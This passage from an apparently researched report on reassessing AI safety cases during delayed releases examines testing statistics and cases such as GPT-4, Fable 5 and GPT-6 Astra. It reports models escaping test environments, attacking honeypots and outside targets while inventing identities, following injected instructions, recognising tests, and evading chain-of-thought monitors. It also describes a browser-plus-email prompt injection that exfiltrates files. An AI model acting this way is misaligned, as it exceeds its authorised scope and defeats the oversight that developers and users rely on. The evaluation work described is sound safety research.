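The pattern Lee and colleagues propose is therefore too lenient if testers use few attempts. A developer could repeat a hacking test after adding a browser, see the score rise from 3 to 6 out of 10, and correctly report no statistically significant deterioration. Elsewhere in the paper, they use a better standard, non-inferiority, in which the developer decides beforehand how much deterioration it could accept and then has to show with confidence that any deterioration is smaller than that.

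The developer can also compare the new result with the level it considers dangerous. In the running example, 22 successes in 100 attempts would be just enough to show, at the usual 5 percent standard, that the true rate is below 30 percent. With ten attempts, only zero successes would be enough. If the model scores 27 percent with the browser, the developer would need more than 600 attempts to show the same thing. It would then probably do better to strengthen the safeguards than to keep testing.

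False alarms are a good reason to repeat only some tests, even when money is no obstacle. If a developer repeats 20 independent tests and nothing has changed, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5 percent level. With 200 attempts, the developer could run all 20 tests ten times each, or run only the four tests that the browser affects 50 times each. The second plan produces fewer false alarms and is much more likely to detect a real change.

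More attempts don't help if the test no longer measures what it should. A model with a browser, for example, can look up leaked test questions. It might also find published tests while it is being tested. DeepMind published its tests for stealth and situational awareness so that other researchers could use them. If a score rises after the developer adds a browser, testers should read the transcripts to see whether the model solved the task or found the answer. They can also block the relevant pages or use unpublished tasks.

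If a model recognises tests and hides an ability both times, the matching scores will look like confirmation that it lacks the ability. The DeepMind reviewers point out that a behavioural test can't distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it and chose not to act on it. Running the same test 42 times would only repeat the error. The developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as results from tasks that look more like ordinary use, or an examination of the model's internal workings.

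### When partial repetition isn't enough

Partial reassessment can fail when several changes interact. Lee and colleagues want to build safety cases from modules that developers can update independently. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing safety cases into parts, because decisions at different stages of development affect one another. Their objection is convincing for new tools. Suppose the developer adds a browser that can only read web pages and an email tool that can only send messages. Testers find each tool acceptable alone. But when the model has both, an attacker can hide an instruction on a web page, and the model may follow it and email the user's private files to the attacker.

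The running example has six events between March and September, which makes 57 combinations of two or more. Nobody will test them all separately, so the developer should test the configuration it plans to release, with every change in place and with current attacks and token budgets. If the result is bad, testers can remove the changes one at a time to find the cause.

The developer may also be wrong about what depends on what. In the table, the security audit stays valid because the product's tools run on separate servers. If engineers moved the browser onto the servers that hold the weights, the audit's assumption would be false, and someone reading only the safety case wouldn't know. The tests may also share a hidden weakness. The DeepMind reviewers found that several of the stealth tests measured overlapping abilities, so a flaw in how DeepMind measured one ability could affect several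 results.

A random check can expose some of these mistakes. The developer repeats a few randomly chosen tests that it had marked "reuse". If any result has really changed, the developer stops trusting its list of dependencies and repeats the full assessment. Suppose the browser affected 3 of the 20 tests marked "reuse". A random sample of five would include at least one of those three about 60 percent of the time. The testers would still need to run each sampled test enough times to notice the change.

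A new threat model is harder to deal with because the original argument contains no claim about it. Suppose researchers show in August that AI agents with browsers can coordinate by leaving messages for one another on public websites. The March safety case covered only one agent at a time, so a developer that just follows the five steps will find no affected assumption and repeat nothing. It has to go back to threat modelling, add claims about groups of agents, and work out which old results are still useful. The March virology score may still be valid, but the developer can no longer assume that its original list of claims is enough to justify the release.

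## What developers did when releases were delayed

In the running example, the developer leaves its postponed model alone from March to September. In most of the delays that AI companies have made public, however, the developer kept changing the model or its safeguards. Several of these delays began because a test or an incident had exposed a problem. Five cases are documented well enough to compare: GPT-4, OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025, Anthropic's Mythos-class models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra.

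Even in these cases, the public record is incomplete. For example, the account of safeguards in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes an internal report, which contains further details that might help attackers. A developer may also have repeated a test without mentioning it in a public document.

### GPT-4 and the version that testers never saw

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It reported in the model's system card that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before the launch. OpenAI hadn't announced an earlier date, so GPT-4 was delayed only in the sense that it was released months after it was trained.

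More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4, and OpenAI used what they found to train the model further, so many of their first results were out of date by March. The system card therefore covers two versions, GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch, and often shows their answers to the same harmful request side by side. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content.

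Some testing was still unfinished after the extra months. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of the model and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. It couldn't fine-tune the model, and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that the centre would have to fine-tune and test the final version itself before anyone could judge these risks reliably. OpenAI then released the model without that test, which it described as a next step.

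The deployment environment also changed during those months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and its users soon began sharing jailbreaks. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot. Microsoft later said the chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4, so some members of the public were using the model about five weeks before its official release.

OpenAI also asked forecasters how waiting longer to release GPT-4 would affect "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would push rivals to move faster and lower their safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental and did not wait. The predicted benefit of delay is unrelated to testing, and the forecasts are not evidence that the existing test results would have stayed valid.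 If OpenAI had waited until September 2023, the earliest results would have been about a year old.

### The open-weight model of 2025

OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 twice in the summer of 2025. In June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a reason unrelated to safety: the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. He announced the second delay on 11 July. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, the company wanted to run extra safety tests and review high-risk areas because it couldn't retract the weights after publishing them. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

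OpenAI's most important test was on a version of the larger gpt-oss model that it never meant to release. Anyone can train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, so OpenAI's researchers did this themselves, as a capable attacker might, and then trained the model to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. They reported that even this version did worse than o3, a model OpenAI ran on its own servers and rated below its "High" risk level.

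Altman hadn't announced any bad result, so the second delay seems to have been a precaution. OpenAI's paper on these tests doesn't separate work done before 11 July from work done after. At least one of the comparisons between gpt-oss and other open models must have come late, because it involved Kimi K2, a powerful open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the same week as the postponement. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but didn't substantially advance them.

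The baseline for marginal risk therefore changed in just three and a half weeks. OpenAI's case also relied on the comparison with o3, which concerned what the model could do regardless of what rivals had released. That comparison is more useful when the weights can't be recalled after release.

### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and an 18-day suspension

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public first got a model of the same class nine weeks later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that these versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released to everyone, while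 Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners.

Results from April therefore couldn't show whether Fable 5 was safe to release. They were for an earlier model, and even Mythos Preview had more than one snapshot. But Anthropic learned from them which safeguards a public version would need. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards.

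Much of that work went into classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and many that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only the margin, where the model's help is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that Fable 5 would refuse more legitimate requests.

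Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern.

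The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified a number of software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic describes three checks before it restored access:

1. It tested whether other models could do the same. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5.
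2. It trained a new classifier against the technique, which blocked it in more than 99 percent of cases.
3. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, CAISI agreed that they were extremely strong.

The first check shows that Amazon's results weren't dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because someone else might have used the same prompts to get more serious help. Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no unique capabilities depends on how many other tasks Anthropic tried, but it doesn't report that number or how many attempts the 99 percent figure is based on.

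The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back the next day. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners. The same underlying model therefore returned on different dates for different users. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration. The end of the controls was partly a political settlement, so we can't treat it as an official finding that the remaining risk was acceptable.

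The repair also made the new classifier flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The recheck was about misuse, so it couldn't be expected to find the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed a month later.

Anthropic and its partners have since proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, based on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to find. A developer could use such a scale as a trigger. In the running example, the jailbreak that researchers published in May would score high on ease of finding from the first day, and the developer would have to test it on the other three criteria. One weakness is that the score for added capability, like marginal risk, falls as rivals release better models, even if the jailbreak does just as much harm.

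### How the Hugging Face incident held up Astra

OpenAI had two reasons to slow GPT-6 Astra. The first was an incident involving other models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra wasn't involved, but the incident showed that OpenAI's test environments might not contain its models, and OpenAI's work on Astra had assumed they would. In the following weeks, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring.

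The second reason came from Astra's own scores. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that tests over the previous few days had been so strong that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
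- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI stopped all internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of cyber risks.

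On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In the main browser test, the model had to find and exploit unknown flaws without expert guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then noticed that the test browser lacked some of the public version's protections. OpenAI asked the model to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Without the second test, critics could have dismissed the result as an attack on a weakened target.

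Outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for cyber risks, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still classified Astra as Critical. If the classification was wrong, it was the safer error, because a Critical model needs stronger safeguards in development and at release.

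OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It started with a limited group of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days. It never published an original release date, so we don't know how long the delay was.

The stages mattered because the same model can do very different things under different access rules. When OpenAI tested whether Astra would write code to prove that a flaw was exploitable, the model completed 2.4 percent of tasks with the standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, the access level for approved security workers. A sign-off for ordinary users would be a poor guide to the risk of giving many more people Daybreak Blue access.

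### What OpenAI tested again

Some of OpenAI's existing tests were no longer good enough for Astra. ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, but partly from memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some of the flaws were not public until August, OpenAI can't have finished this test before then, so the results were at most about a month old when Astra was released.

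It built other tests directly from the July incident. In one, it took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a honeypot, a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the honeypot in 55.4 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. In another test, agents could find a message board with instructions to do something improper, such as revealing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52 percent of the time, and Astra never followed them.

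OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on these situations, which makes the results more convincing than a pass on a familiar test. OpenAI also rightly warned that a zero in this one setting doesn't prove that the model will respect every limit. AISI confirmed this with its own test, a simulated hacking challenge in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, or 12 percent. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. In these attacks, it sometimes invented identities or made honest contributions to a software project first, to win the developers' trust.

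AISI couldn't tell how much of this behaviour was due to Astra suspecting it was in a simulation. The same doubt applies to the good results. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 percent of samples at one high effort setting and 51 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way.

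In a larger test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from its own staff and had both models continue from the same point in each. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases with Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The improvement is probably real, although Astra again mentioned being tested in its reasoning more often than Sol did. If Astra's rate held in general use, which OpenAI cautions against assuming, there would be about 630 serious cases per million tasks.

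For misuse, OpenAI first repeated attacks from earlier testing periods to check whether old jailbreaks had started working again, and found no significant decline in the model's resistance to them. It then searched for new jailbreaks and found several that got the model to help develop attacks. OpenAI added defences against these and was still testing them when it published the system card. Using both kinds of test suits a delayed release, because a change may have broken existing protections and attackers may have found new methods since the earlier tests.

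The biology results show how refusals can hide a model's capability. Astra scored 63 percent on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge for making biological weapons, below OpenAI's warning level of 80 percent, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct, to be cautious, the score rose to 90 percent. A developer that retrains its model during a delay to refuse more, then repeats a capability test, could easily mistake a lower score for lower capability.

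OpenAI also found a fault in another biology test by reading what models had done in it. Models had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many do. But a label in the test software contained "single_true", and some earlier versions of the model inferred from it that only one did. OpenAI is retiring the test, but it had begun work on replacements before testing Astra, so the delay wasn't the reason.

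Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on one measure. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, revealed less about bad behaviour, which matters because OpenAI relies on monitors that read this reasoning. Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote there. When the reasoning was of moderate length, it followed instructions about how to write it 61 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the older model. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions usually did much better, but instructed versions of Astra sometimes evaded those too. OpenAI released the model mainly because it behaved better in most tests. The company promises not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new evidence of good behaviour, but it doesn't state the limit, so outsiders can't tell when a later model has passed it.

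### How little of the delay outsiders got

Nearly four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning and the release, but the outside testers got only a few days. SecureBio had four days and Apollo had three. Apollo had only two days of fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. AISI reported that it had limited time and couldn't finish its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent.

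OpenAI may have had a reasonable motive for waiting. It was changing Astra and its safeguards throughout August, so a tester who started on 7 August might have spent weeks on a version that would never be released. Apollo's version was "near-final", which suggests that OpenAI waited for a representative one. But testers can answer many questions without the final version. They could have built their simulations and run first trials on an early snapshot, then repeated the most important trials at the end. SecureBio's later testing of GPT-6.2 Astra was closer to this approach, with updated versions arriving partway through.

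OpenAI kept correcting its account after the release. On 9 September it clarified which tests it had built after training and what their limits were. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. It also published results from slightly revised versions of several behaviour tests. On the revised honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 59.6 percent of the time. The figure had been 56 percent in the 1 September announcement, 55.4 percent in the original system card, and 48 percent in the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for what seems to be the same test. All four figures support the same conclusion, but anyone comparing Astra's September score with a later model's would first have to find out which version of the test produced each score.

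The product changed too. On 29 September, 26 days after the release, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", agents that run all the time and use Astra as their model. Such an agent has more chances to make a serious mistake or encounter hidden instructions than a chatbot that waits for a question. OpenAI at least dated the change and recorded it in the same document as the original assessment, so readers can see that the original September tests came first.

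### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. CBS News reported in September that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for doing so. A developer can't assume that a new version keeps its predecessor's good behaviour, even when the version number has barely changed.

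The decision concerned only one model. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI upgraded Sol, its cheaper model, to version 6.1 at its developer conference. The next public version of Astra, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November.

Two risk ratings rose in that time. In September, OpenAI had judged GPT-6 Astra to be below its High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public OpenAI model to reach that level. GPT-6.2 Sol was rated Critical for cybersecurity, up from the High rating GPT-6 Sol received on 22 September. Within eight weeks, OpenAI had put Critical cyber capability into a model that costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra. It tightened its filters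 and monitoring at the same time, but a developer whose September sign-off relied on such capability being expensive would have had to reconsider it.

This is the least documented of the five cases. Press accounts of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra give no scores, pass mark or dates for the tests. Neither Webtekno nor InfoCity explains whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a corrected version of the shelved model or a separate one. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra thoroughly on biology, but OpenAI had held back 6.1 for a different reason. OpenAI probably repeated the test that 6.1 had failed before it released 6.2. To show that the problem was solved, it would need to publish both models' results on the same version of that test.

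### New evidence or only time

New evidence caused three of these interruptions. Amazon's report led to the suspension of Fable 5, the July incident and the August tests delayed Astra, and a failed internal test stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic similarly restricted Mythos Preview because of what testing had shown about its abilities. By contrast, OpenAI took more time to look for problems before releasing GPT-4 and when it delayed the open-weight model a second time, without announcing that it had found a decisive one.

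None of the five matches the running example, in which a company approves a finished model and then simply waits to release it. This probably reflects what companies announce more than how often such delays happen. Developers rarely publish release dates in advance, so they can move a launch from April to September for commercial reasons without anyone outside the company noticing.

Such quiet delays may need more discipline than public ones. Anthropic knew what to repair and test after Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak, and OpenAI knew which behaviour to look for after the Hugging Face incident. A developer whose launch has slipped because of a marketing plan has no such prompt, so it will find an assumption that no longer holds only if it goes through the list. But a company under pressure to fix one problem, as in the documented cases, may check little else.

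| Case | Version tested | Why the developer held it | What changed meanwhile | Known tests before release or return | Missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023 | Early and launch versions; one outside group saw only early ones | Planned safety work | Further training; the launch of ChatGPT | Refusals and harmful answers in the launch version | A test of the final version for copying itself, which OpenAI left as a next step |
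| Open-weight model, July to August 2025 | Normal version and one trained for misuse | Extra safety tests before an irreversible release | Kimi K2 came out | Biology and hacking at full effort; comparison with other open models | Which tests OpenAI ran because of the delay |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5, April to June 2026 | Mythos Preview, then a later model | Strong hacking ability | A new model; larger safety margin | New classifiers and the later model | How far the April results influenced the June decision |
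| Fable 5 suspension, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | The released model with old and new safeguards | Government order after a jailbreak report | New classifier | The reported technique; government tests of the safeguards | Number of attempts; the government's reasons for lifting the order |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Several versions, some near-final | The July incident, then possible Critical cyber capability | Security, monitoring and safeguards | Hacking, staying in scope, old and new jailbreaks | Original release date; the limit on weaker monitoring |
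| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September 2026 | An internal version | It didn't reliably stay in scope | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead | Outside biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra | Scores, pass mark, and how the two models are related |
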